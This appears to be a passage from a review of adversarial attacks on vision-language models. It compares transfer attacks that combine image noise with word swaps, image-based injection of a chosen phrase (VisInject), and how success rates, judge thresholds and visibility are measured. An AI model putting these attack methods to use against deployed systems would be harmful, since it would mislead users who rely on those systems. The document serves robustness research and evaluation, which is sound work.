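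Captions also mention things the picture doesn't show. If a caption says that a dog is playing under its owner's guidance but the owner is out of view, pushing the image away from "owner" wastes part of the noise. SimVLA therefore leaves out the least relevant word of each altered caption while it optimises the noise. It also uses an existing optimiser designed to find noise that stays effective when the image changes slightly.

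They argue that the last text stage fits the attack too closely to the surrogate. In SGA, this stage lowered the average image-caption similarity on ALBEF from −0.083 to −0.093, but it also lowered the attack's success rate on CLIP-ViT from 35.7% to 32.4%. SimVLA leaves this stage out.

On Flickr30K, SimVLA's attacks transferred better than those of SA-AET, the strongest earlier method tested, by 8 to 15 percentage points for every pair of models. SimVLA took 2,873 seconds, compared with 8,040 for SA-AET, and used less than half the graphics memory. The time ratio is approximate because SA-AET ran on a different graphics card. Most of the time difference comes from SA-AET's more elaborate optimisation. Dropping the third stage saved little time, shortening SGA's run by only 179 of 3,213 seconds and SA-AET's by 285 seconds.

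Using the image to choose the word matters most for transfer to CLIP-ViT. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the full method succeeded in 52.5% of cases. Choosing the word from the text alone lowered this to 41.6%, and restoring the third stage lowered it to 45.8%. Keeping the irrelevant words lowered it by only one percentage point.

Ren and colleagues also say that dropping the third stage benefits all three earlier methods on average. Their results support this for SGA but not for SA-AET, whose average over twelve measurements falls from 37.2% to 36.9%.

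*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer method, RAO, transfers better than SimVLA. With ALBEF as the surrogate, RAO averaged 71.1% on three other models and SimVLA averaged 62.0%. Like SimVLA, RAO changes the text once and then the image, but its searches are more elaborate. It tries substitutes at every position in the caption and compares each result with the whole photograph and five crops of it. To make the image noise, it mixes gradients from earlier steps with random weights and keeps the mixtures that help. The result therefore seems to support using two stages more than it supports keeping the optimisation simple.

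### What each change contributes

Ren and colleagues also tested noise and word swaps separately. In this table, ALBEF is the surrogate, and the model has to find a caption for each Flickr30K photograph. An attack succeeds if a correct caption ranked first before the change and none does afterwards. CLIP-CNN is a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder.

| Change | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
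|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise alone (PGD) | 57.0% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| One word alone (BERT-Attack) | 11.6% | 12.8% | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| Both, chosen separately (Sep-Attack) | 69.5% | 18.6% | 29.8% | 32.2% |
| SGA | 97.0% | 45.8% | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| SimVLA | 94.8% | 63.7% | 52.5% | 56.7% |

The noise loses most of its effect outside ALBEF, even on TCL, which has the same architecture. The word swap does more damage on both versions of CLIP than on ALBEF, the model used to choose it. A weakness shared between models, the usual explanation for transfer, doesn't explain this well, because words chosen on CLIP-ViT itself succeeded there in 28.3% of cases, slightly less often than words chosen on ALBEF. As with the substitutions in the previous section, the result depends mainly on the model under test, and CLIP seems to lose the match between image and text more easily.

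The same word swaps succeed more often in the reverse task, finding the photograph for a caption, where their success rate on CLIP-ViT is 43.2%. Each caption has only one correct photograph, whereas each photograph has five correct captions and the model needs to find only one of them.

If the image noise and the word change worked independently, Sep-Attack would succeed on CLIP-ViT in about 35% of cases (1 − 0.917 × 0.708). It succeeded in 29.8%, hardly more than the word change alone, and on CLIP-CNN it did slightly worse than the word change alone. The two changes may partly cancel each other out, or both may succeed on the same weakly matched pairs. Co-Attack's joint objective made almost no difference here, with success rates of 69.9% on ALBEF and 29.6% on CLIP-ViT.

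RAO's two changes combine better. Shen and colleagues computed them on CLIP-ViT and tested them on TCL:

| Task | Image alone | Text alone | Expected if independent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the caption | 13.9% | 20.1% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Finding the photograph | 18.7% | 40.4% | 51.5% | 53.0% |

Changing the image and text together succeeds only two or three points more often than estimated for independent changes. In a well-designed joint attack, the two changes therefore don't cancel each other out, but their independent effects would explain nearly all of its success.

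Ren and colleagues also varied the size of each change in SimVLA. On CLIP-ViT, replacing a second word raised the success rate from 52.5% to 69.3%, while increasing the noise budget from 2 to 8 raised it only to 63.3%. On TCL, the two increases had similar effects, raising the rate to 80.4% and 82.8%. Noise from ALBEF evidently works better against TCL, which shares its architecture. Replacing five words raised the success rate on CLIP-ViT to 93.9%, but that changes much of a short caption.

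### Is the altered caption still true?

Like the word substitutions in the previous section, joint attacks can make a caption false, so that a model is right to reject it. They limit how many words are replaced but often don't restrict what the substitutes mean. SimVLA increases this risk because it replaces the word most closely tied to the picture with the substitute that fits the picture least.

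Ren and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.95 between the original words and their replacements. This is weak evidence that the captions were still true, because words with incompatible meanings, such as "red" and "blue", can also have similar vectors. The researchers do not report having people check the captions.

*HQA-VLAttack* restricts the substitutes instead. It uses word vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart, and accepts only words with a cosine similarity above 0.4 to the original. For words without such a vector, it uses BERT's suggestions. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the full attack, including noise, succeeded on CLIP-ViT in 52.2% of cases, about as often as SimVLA. An attack can therefore apparently be strong without using antonyms. But 0.4 is a loose limit, and the method still picks the candidate that matches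 the photograph least. For a photograph of a canoe, it might choose "ship" over "kayak".

A match may fail because the caption lost its original word, as well as because it gained a false one. Ren and colleagues tested a defence that deletes the attacker's replacement word, assuming its position is known. SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT fell only from 32.4% to 27.9%, although the image noise also remained. Losing the original word seems to matter more than gaining a wrong one. The shortened caption may be true but fit other photographs equally well, so a lower rank for the right pair is not clearly an error.

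The drop in rank is also usually small. Word swaps chosen on ALBEF pushed every correct caption out of first place on CLIP-ViT for 29.2% of photographs, but out of the top ten for only 6.2%.

The objection is most serious for Ren and colleagues' tests on generative models. They showed each model an altered photograph and caption, asked whether the two matched, and counted every answer of "mismatch" as a successful attack. They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 1,000 pairs and the other models on 5,000.

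| Model | SGA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.6% | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.4% | 22.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 31.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0% | 19.2% | 45.2% |

Ren and colleagues prompted the models to ignore small differences but to answer "mismatch" if a main object or important attribute was clearly absent or contradicted. If an attack had changed "horse" to "bike", "mismatch" was therefore the correct answer. They don't report how often the models answered "mismatch" for unaltered pairs, so LLaVA may simply reject most captions, altered or not.

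The ranking of the methods also suggests that the result depends on the words. SA-AET transfers better than SGA between retrieval models, yet it "fooled" GPT-5.5 less than half as often. Both methods change one word and use the same small noise budget, so the most likely explanation is that SGA's words contradict the pictures more often. Testing the altered captions with clean photographs, and the noisy photographs with the original captions, would show how much each change contributed. The current figures are weak evidence of how easily GPT-5.5 can be misled.

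### Captions and answers from generative models

Captioning avoids this problem because the model receives no caption, so only the noise can mislead it. Shen and colleagues computed changes on ALBEF for retrieval and tested the images on BLIP, a model that writes captions. The CIDEr score was 133.0 on clean images:

| Attack | CIDEr on BLIP |
|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 125.2 |
| SGA | 115.5 |
| SimVLA | 114.0 |
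| SA-AET | 107.7 |
| RAO | 104.6 |

Even RAO, which succeeded in 62% to 80% of retrieval cases on models other than ALBEF, lowered the caption score by only about a fifth. Noise with the same budget does far more harm when the tester has access to the model's encoder, as in the experiments by Mei and colleagues described earlier.

SimVLA's noise also did less harm to generated captions than SA-AET's. In Ren and colleagues' retrieval tests on BLIP, however, SimVLA succeeded in 57.2% of cases and SA-AET in 43.3%. Much of SimVLA's advantage therefore seems to come from its changes to the text, and it disappears when the task has no caption to alter. Retrieval results are a poor guide to how much an attack will harm generated captions.

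Visual question answering does have a text to change. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, designed a joint attack for it. They trained a surrogate that turns an image and a question into one vector close to the vector of the correct answer. The attack then minimises

cos(h(x + δ, q′), a)

where h is the surrogate, δ the noise, q′ the altered question and a the vector of the correct answer. The noise budget is 8.

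The method updates the image and the question together in every step. It represents each word of the question as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, so that it can use gradients to adjust the question in small steps. Two penalties discourage questions that read unnaturally or differ too much in meaning from the original. At the end, the method samples words from these probabilities.

The researchers tested 1,000 examples from each of two sets, one of ordinary visual questions and one that tests reasoning about photographs. The models had originally answered all of these examples correctly. VLAttack, an earlier method that also changes both the image and the text, queries the model under test.

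| Model and task | Co-Attack | VLAttack | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, questions | 35.1% | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| BLIP, questions | 14.2% | 48.8% | 91.0% |
| GIT, questions | 51.2% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| ViLT, reasoning | 40.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| BLIP, reasoning | 8.7% | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| GIT, reasoning | 18.7% | 41.8% | 54.5% |

The coordinated attack does best in every comparison, though its lead is less than two percentage points for GIT on ordinary questions. On ViLT, it beats VLAttack by 16 percentage points, which the paper's text gives as a relative figure of 21 percent. The surrogate model is a version of ViLT, which probably helps the attack against that model.

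Ramesh Babu and colleagues count any changed answer as a success, but if the altered question means something different, a different answer may be correct. Their penalty on changes in meaning should reduce this problem, but they don't report how often people would still give the original answer. They also didn't run their method on the image or the question alone, so the high success rates don't show how much coordinating the two changes contributed.

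## How is robustness measured, and why do published success rates disagree?

The same attack on the same model can have a success rate of 68% or 6%, depending on how closely the model's description must match the target. Published rates also differ because researchers test different models, use different surrogate models and often use only 100 image pairs. When two groups tested the same model with the same match threshold and 1,000 pairs, their rates for three attacks agreed within about one percentage point.

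### Accuracy drop and visual gain

When each question has one correct answer, the basic measure is the accuracy drop, clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed inputs. A ten-point drop is a small loss for a model that relies heavily on the image and a large one for a model that hardly uses it. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model without any image and calculated

visual gain = accuracy on clean inputs − accuracy without the image

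relative corruption error (RCE) = accuracy drop / visual gain × 100%

An RCE of 0% means that the distortion did no harm, and 100% means that it removed the whole benefit of having the image. Above 100%, the model would have done better with no image. These are the most harmful distortions for two of the models in VLM-RobustBench:

| | Molmo2-8B on MMBench | Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
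| Accuracy, clean | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy, no image | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, distorted | 54.5% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy drop | 33.9 points | 7.4 points |
| RCE | 70% | 104% |

Molmo2 lost over four times as many points, but it still did better with the distorted image than with no image. Qwen did slightly worse with the distorted image than with none, but only by 0.3 points, which is one or two of the 532 questions.

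RCE is also unreliable when the visual gain is small. If removing the image switches a fifth of Qwen's answers between right and wrong, the standard error of its visual gain is about 1.9 points. The true gain could then plausibly be between 3.4 and 10.8 points, and the same 7.4-point drop would give an RCE between 69% and 218%.

Even when the measurements are precise, the two scores can give different impressions of fragility. Averaged over all 133 settings, Gemma 3 lost about the same accuracy on MMBench (2.8 points) as on MMMU-Pro (2.6 points), but its RCE was almost four times as high on MMMU-Pro (24.2% versus 6.4%). Each drop is the RCE multiplied by the visual gain, and Gemma gained much less from the images in MMMU-Pro.

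### The worst of 133 settings

The largest measured drop among many settings tends to overstate the true worst case, because it often comes from a setting whose drop the sample of questions happened to exaggerate. Suppose no distortion had any real effect on MMMU-Pro accuracy, but each randomly switched 12% of answers between right and wrong. The measured drop for one setting would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the largest of 133 independent drops would average about 3.9 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because the settings share the same questions, which makes their errors correlated.

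Both Molmo2 models have a worst-case drop of 5.6 points on MMMU-Pro, and chance may account for much of it. The worst-case drops of 26 to 34 points on MMBench are far too large to explain this way. The maximum and the average can also differ widely. Qwen3-VL-4B has a worst-case RCE of 104% on MMMU-Pro but an average RCE of −6.8%, which means that, on average, the distortions raised its score by about half a point.

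Saxena and colleagues also count "severe failures", settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For Gemma 3, that threshold is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro. The model had 11 severe failures on MMBench and 36 on MMMU-Pro, where answering 18 fewer questions correctly is enough to qualify.

A tester can avoid the bias by using half the questions to find the worst setting and the other half to measure its drop.

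### Scoring a free description

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the output differs from the correct label. This rule works for one-word answers, but for a full description it would count a change from "a dog on the grass" to "a dog on a lawn" as a success, so testers need a way to compare meanings.

One way to score a targeted attack is to check the model's description for keywords from the target image, as Li and colleagues did. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) gave each target image three keywords and asked GPT-4o which of them the description mentioned or implied. They were testing VISTA, a transfer attack they introduced in October 2026. VISTA covers parts of a picture with grey squares, records how a model's descriptions change, and concentrates the noise on the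 regions that change them most. One version gets these descriptions from the closed model under attack, using 121 queries per image, and the other gets them from the open model Qwen3-VL.

They also used the more common method described earlier, in which a language model judges how similar the descriptions of the perturbed image and the target are. These are the results on GPT-5 for 100 image pairs, with a noise budget of 16:

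| Method | ASR by the judge, threshold 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 87% | 63% | 24% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 91% | 42% | 30% |
| VISTA, querying GPT-5 | 97% | 91% | 39% | 22% |

VISTA has the highest attack success rate, by one image pair. But M-Attack conveyed two or more keywords far more often, and FOA-Attack conveyed all three most often. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would hide these differences.

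### What the judge's threshold means

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PRAFAttack, includes the instructions given to the judge for scoring on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from 0.3 to 0.5 are for descriptions that share a general theme but otherwise differ. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are for descriptions of the same subject with details missing or a different perspective, and scores above 0.8 require closely related descriptions of the same subject. The judge is also told to ignore fine details.

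With a threshold of 0.3, an attack can therefore count as successful even when the model's description has a different subject from the target. If the target shows a child eating birthday cake, a description of biscuits on a kitchen table might meet the threshold.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy rescored VISTA's results at four thresholds, using the version that queries the closed model:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
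|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The threshold also changes how the models compare. At 0.3, the attack succeeds 1.4 times as often on GPT-5 as on Claude, and at 0.8 it succeeds four times as often. GPT-5 looks clearly more vulnerable than Gemini at the loosest threshold but not at the strictest.

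The ranking of attacks with similar success rates can also change with the threshold. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, MPCAttack had a higher success rate than M-Attack-V2 at a threshold of 0.5 (87.9% versus 83.9%), but a lower one at 0.8 (38.3% versus 39.5%). PRAFAttack led at every threshold, though its margin over MPCAttack varied from 4.6 to 16 percentage points.

The average similarity score, which needs no threshold, shows whether successes are clear or marginal. VISTA's open-model version had an ASR of 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 57% on a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its average similarity was 0.27 on Claude and 0.51 on Gemini. The successful attacks on Claude can therefore have averaged at most 0.45.

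### Checking the judge

Human annotators agreed well with the judge at a threshold of 0.3. Without seeing the judge's decisions, three annotators checked 300 of the descriptions produced by VISTA's open-model version. By majority vote, they counted 77.7% as matching the target, while the judge counted 79.3%. The majority vote matched the judge's decision on 93.7% of the descriptions.

Raw agreement looks high whenever nearly all attacks succeed, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report Cohen's kappa:

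κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For GPT-5, the annotators accepted 92% of the descriptions and the judge accepted 93%. Two raters accepting descriptions at random at these rates would agree 86% of the time. The annotators and the judge agreed 95% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all three models, kappa was 0.81.

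The check shows that the judge was about as lenient as these annotators. But only 35% of the GPT-5 descriptions conveyed two or more of the three keywords, so the annotators must often have accepted a fairly general resemblance. People told to look for the target's main objects and actions might have been stricter.

The wording of the request had little effect on success rates. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked for descriptions in four ways, from "Describe this image" to a request for detail about the main subject, each model's success rate varied by at most three percentage points.

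A judge can also find matches that no attack caused. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested four older attacks. Their success rates were 0% to 2% on 11 of the 12 models in the main comparisons, but 9% to 16% on the other, Gemma 3 27B. Their average similarity scores were 0.22 to 0.27 on Gemma and below 0.08 on the other models. Gemma may give vague descriptions that resemble one another whatever the image shows. M-Attack's 18.9% success rate on Gemma is therefore weak evidence that it works. Comparing descriptions of the unperturbed source images with those of the target images would show how many matches occur without an attack.

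### Disrupting an answer and choosing it

An attack can ruin a model's answer without producing the one the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) scored these two outcomes separately in *VisInject*. They optimised images to make open models write one of seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com". They then used a pretrained network from the older method AnyAttack to turn each image into noise with a budget of 16, and added the noise to three photographs and four screenshots. Four models answered 15 harmless questions about the clean and perturbed versions, for a total of 6,615 pairs of answers.

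According to the paper's discussion, the noise changed 100% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, but only 0.41% contained the target. The results table instead gives 0.091% for the exact target phrase (2 of 2,205 answers) and 0.907% for any trace of it (20 answers). A rate of 0.41% would be nine answers, and the paper doesn't explain how they were counted. By any of these counts, the attack almost never got the target into an answer. In one of the two exact matches, the model described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser and wrote the target address.

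The 100% figure overstates the disruption because it counts every answer whose text was less than 85% similar to the original, including harmless rewording. A language model used as a judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 79.2% of cases. Liu and Lao don't report how many answers random noise of the same strength would change.

The low delivery rate reflects this attack more than attacks in general. AnyAttack's network was not designed to carry an exact phrase, and the method succeeded in at most 3% of cases on any model in Wang, Ma and colleagues' tests. The coconut experiment described earlier showed that white-box noise computed through the whole model can make the model write chosen words much more often.

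The overall disruption rate of 66.4% combines three models that changed nearly all their answers with a fourth, BLIP-2, that changed none of its 2,205. Liu and Lao suggest that the module between BLIP-2's encoder and its language model, which compresses each image into 32 vectors, filters out the noise. An error in how the images reached the model is at least as plausible, because Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, fooled a larger BLIP-2 model in 99.4% of cases with half the noise budget.

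For more effective attacks, the gap between disruption and control is smaller but still large. Wang, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 judge separately whether a model was fooled and whether its description matched the target. These are their results for M-Attack on 100 images:

| Model | Budget | Fooled | Matched the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 87% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 16 | 79% | 45% |
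| Claude 3.5 | 16 | 52% | 7% |

If a paper reported only a "success rate" for Claude 3.5, it could give either 52% or 7%.

### M-Attack from 6% to 96%

Because so many papers use M-Attack as a baseline, its results show how much the test conditions matter. All the rates below use a budget of 16:

| Tested by | Model | Criterion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, who introduced it | GPT-4o | similarity 0.3 | 95% |
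| Wang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | similarity 0.5 | 68.1% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | similarity 0.9 | 6.4% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | GPT-4o | match with a written target | 47% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | similarity 0.3 | 96% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | similarity 0.5 | 23.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | similarity 0.5 | 23.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | similarity 0.3 | 40% |
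| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | similarity 0.5 | 42.1% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | similarity 0.3 | 9% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues rescored the same descriptions, so the fall from 68.1% to 6.4% is due entirely to the change in threshold. The model matters almost as much. At a threshold of 0.5, their success rate for M-Attack was 68.1% on GPT-4o but 23.0% on GPT-5.4. Newer models aren't always harder to fool, though. The rate rose from 44.2% on Claude 4.6 to 52.7% on Claude 4.7. Li and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but they used a threshold of 0.3, and their result is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

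The two results for GPT-5.4 are encouraging. Wang, Ma and colleagues worked separately from Yuan and colleagues, and their success rates are also close for FOA-Attack (27.6% and 27.3%) and M-Attack-V2 (36.9% and 37.9%). Both groups used 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold can't explain the disagreement over Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lowering it can only raise the success rate, yet Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the lower threshold and found a rate less than a quarter as high. With 100 pairs, the gap is also too wide to be due to chance. The choice of surrogates is a plausible cause, because Zhao and colleagues' rates on Claude 3.7, described earlier, ranged from 6% to 70% depending on the CLIP encoders they used, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list M-Attack's surrogates only as an "ensemble". Differences in the version of Claude or in image preparation could also contribute.

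This disagreement affects VISTA's main result, a 70% success rate on Claude, compared with 20% for FOA-Attack and 9% for M-Attack. At a threshold of 0.5, VISTA's rate on Claude was 31%, whereas Yuan and colleagues obtained 42.1% with M-Attack and 49.2% with FOA-Attack under the same threshold and model. The two studies used different image pairs, so this doesn't prove that VISTA is weaker, but much of its apparent advantage may come from poorly performing baselines.

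Researchers sometimes change a baseline deliberately. Yuan and colleagues disclose that they switched off the part of M-Attack-V2 that retrieves photographs related to the target, so that every method worked from a single target image. Their success rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 is close to the one that Wang, Ma and colleagues obtained with the default settings. The change could matter more in other tests, since retrieval added about 12 points on GPT-6 Luna in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

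Outsiders can't rerun a test on a closed model once the company has replaced it, so they have to rely on records of the original test. Liu and Lao uploaded one of their images to ChatGPT by hand and report that GPT-4o noticed the distortion and read the code correctly. They didn't keep the transcript, so no one can check the result.

### How much 100 image pairs can show

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n image pairs, the standard error of its success rate is

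√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a rate of 60%, this is 4.9 points for 100 pairs and 1.5 points for 1,000. A 95% interval is usually the rate plus or minus about two standard errors, but near 0% or 100% this can give impossible values. For 97 successes in 100, the upper limit would be 100.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use the Wilson interval instead, which stays within the possible range:

| Model | Method | ASR | 95% interval |
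|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | M-Attack | 96% | 90.2–98.4% |
| GPT-5 | VISTA, querying GPT-5 | 97% | 91.5–99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | FOA-Attack | 20% | 13.3–28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA, querying Claude | 70% | 60.4–78.1% |

The one-point lead on GPT-5 is not meaningful, and the paper advises caution about it. The difference on Claude is far too large to be due to the sample of pairs. However, the interval doesn't account for a badly configured baseline, or for variation from the random crops used in optimisation, the judge and the model's changing answers.

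One method can be better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap. If both were tested on the same image pairs, a tester can compare them by counting the pairs on which only one succeeded. Suppose one attack succeeds on 64 of 100 pairs and another on 55, and their intervals overlap. If the first alone succeeded on 11 pairs and the second alone on 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally strong. Papers seldom publish the per-pair results needed for this comparison.

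Testing more models doesn't make up for a small set of images. PRAFAttack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 69% on a random sample of 100 pairs and 60.8% on all 1,000. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested four other models on the same 100 pairs, and those rates were also 5 to 7 points higher than on the full set. The sample was evidently a little easier to attack than the full set, which raised every model's result.

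### How visible is the change?

Success rates are comparable only if the perturbations are about equally visible. Two patterns with the same noise budget ε can look quite different if one uses the full allowance everywhere and the other only in places. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the typical change instead of the largest:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r) decibels

Here r is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change. A higher PSNR means weaker noise. Moving every value by 16 gives about 24 decibels. Solving the formula for r turns the published figures back into colour levels:

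| Noise | Budget | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, in *SGHA-Attack* | 8 | 33.8 dB | 5.2 levels |
| M-Attack, in *SGHA-Attack* | 16 | 28.8 dB | 9.3 levels |
| VISTA | 16 | 30.2 dB | 7.9 levels |
| VisInject | 16 | 25.2 dB | 14.0 levels |

VisInject's typical change is nearly twice as large as VISTA's, although both papers report a budget of 16.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of small areas in two images. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured 0.89 for M-Attack at a budget of 8 and 0.75 at 16. They measured 0.69 for AdvDiffVLM, which redraws the picture with an image generator and has no budget. SSIM therefore allows some comparison between noise and other kinds of change, but harmless changes also lower the score. Shifting a detailed photograph by two pixels can lower both SSIM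 and PSNR considerably, though a person would hardly notice.

LPIPS, the measure Cheng and colleagues used to equalise their distortions, compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and usually follows human judgement more closely. But optimised noise is designed to change a network's features, so LPIPS may overstate how different the image looks to a person.

Only a test with people measures visibility directly, and it has to include unmodified images. Signal detection theory provides a score, d′, that combines how often people recognise perturbed images with how often they wrongly suspect clean ones. It is 0 when people can't tell the two apart, and it doesn't depend on how readily they suspect an image. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, d′ comes to about 1.9 at a budget of 16 and 0.9 at a budget of 8, so the noise was roughly half as easy to detect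 at the lower budget but still detectable.

### What a comparable report must state

- The exact version of each model, the date of the test, the image size, the prompt and the settings for generating answers.
- For optimised noise, the budget, the surrogates, the number and size of the steps, and any queries to the model under test. For fixed manipulations, the full list with their strengths and the rule for choosing among them.
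- Whether success means any wrong answer or a chosen one, and whether the rate includes questions the model already got wrong.
- The judge model, its instructions and its threshold, including whether a score exactly at the threshold counts. Results at several thresholds are better, along with the average score and a check by people.
- Accuracy on clean inputs and without the image, and how often clean inputs, repeated queries and random noise of the same strength meet the criterion for success.
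- The number of images, an interval for each rate, and the result for every image so that others can compare methods on the same pairs.
- For a worst case, the number of settings tried and the drop on questions that played no part in choosing the setting.
- Whether the researchers reran the baselines or copied the published rates, any changes they made to them, and an explanation if a rerun falls far short of the original result.
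- PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS in addition to ε, and how often people detect perturbed images and wrongly suspect clean ones.
- How often people still give the original answer to the perturbed input.

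## Is optimised noise worse than simple manipulation?

Optimised noise does far more damage than random noise of about the same strength, and probably more than a simple edit that changes the picture as little. But "worse" can also mean doing more damage for the same effort and knowledge of the model, or causing more failures in ordinary use. Simple changes compare well on effort, especially when a tester can try many and keep the one that works. They also cause nearly all the failures in ordinary use, because optimised noise doesn't arise by accident.

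### Why aligned noise is so much stronger

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of d input values, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and every weight has the same size w but may be positive or negative. The tester may raise or lower each value by ε. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds εw to the score, and the total shift is

εw · d

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel out. Each has an average of zero and a variance of ε²w², and the variances of independent contributions add up to dε²w². The typical shift is the square root of this:

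εw · √d

Both patterns change every value by exactly ε, but the aligned one moves the score √d times as far. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used the same reasoning to explain why tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output.

Even partial alignment with the gradient makes noise much more effective. If 52.5% of the signs are right, the shift is 5% of the maximum, which is still 19 times the typical effect (one standard deviation) of random noise. This may partly explain why noise computed on a surrogate can work on another model whose gradients agree only slightly with the surrogate's.

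The weights in a real model differ in size, so the ratio becomes Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). This is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and 39 if only 1% of the inputs matter. A large shift doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the clean score also sums many inputs and may be far from the point where the answer changes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. In the experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), harmful perturbations became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew, but this could be due to either high-dimensional geometry or the design of neural networks.

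Neural networks are also not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the image. They measured noise by its Euclidean length, which makes the ratio √d whatever the weights are. They also considered a limited search, in which the tester draws m random directions and finds the best combination of them. The noise then has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If m is 1% of d, it has to be only ten times as long, so even mostly random noise can change the label while still being small.

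In tests on two ImageNet classifiers, this formula was accurate to within 4% on average for values of m down to a hundredth of d. Smaller values were not tested, so the factor of about 400 for a single random direction is an extrapolation. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate it with one photograph of a cauliflower, in which random noise strong enough to change the label was plainly visible.

### Random noise as a control

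In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026) make the most direct comparison on VLMs. They ran ten steps of PGD through the vision encoder with a budget of 4, then tested the models on 77,198 questions from GQA. As a control, they added Gaussian noise to the same images and clipped it to the same budget. Some questions were about objects and others about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana.

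| Model and questions | Clean | Optimised noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 85.7% | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, relations | 57.3% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B, objects | 68.1% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, relations | 53.3% | 37.7% | 53.0% |

The optimised noise could be about twice as strong as the Gaussian noise. It can change every value by 4 levels, while the Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 2 levels, typically changes values by about 1.9 levels after clipping. This difference can hardly explain why optimised noise caused losses of 8 to 21 points while Gaussian noise caused losses of at most 0.2.

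The experiment probably also understates the damage optimised noise can do. In a second version, the researchers limited only the total energy of the noise, so the search could use every pattern allowed in the first version and many others. A perfect search would therefore have lowered LLaVA's overall accuracy at least as far as the first version did, to 42.8%, but accuracy fell only to 53.9%.

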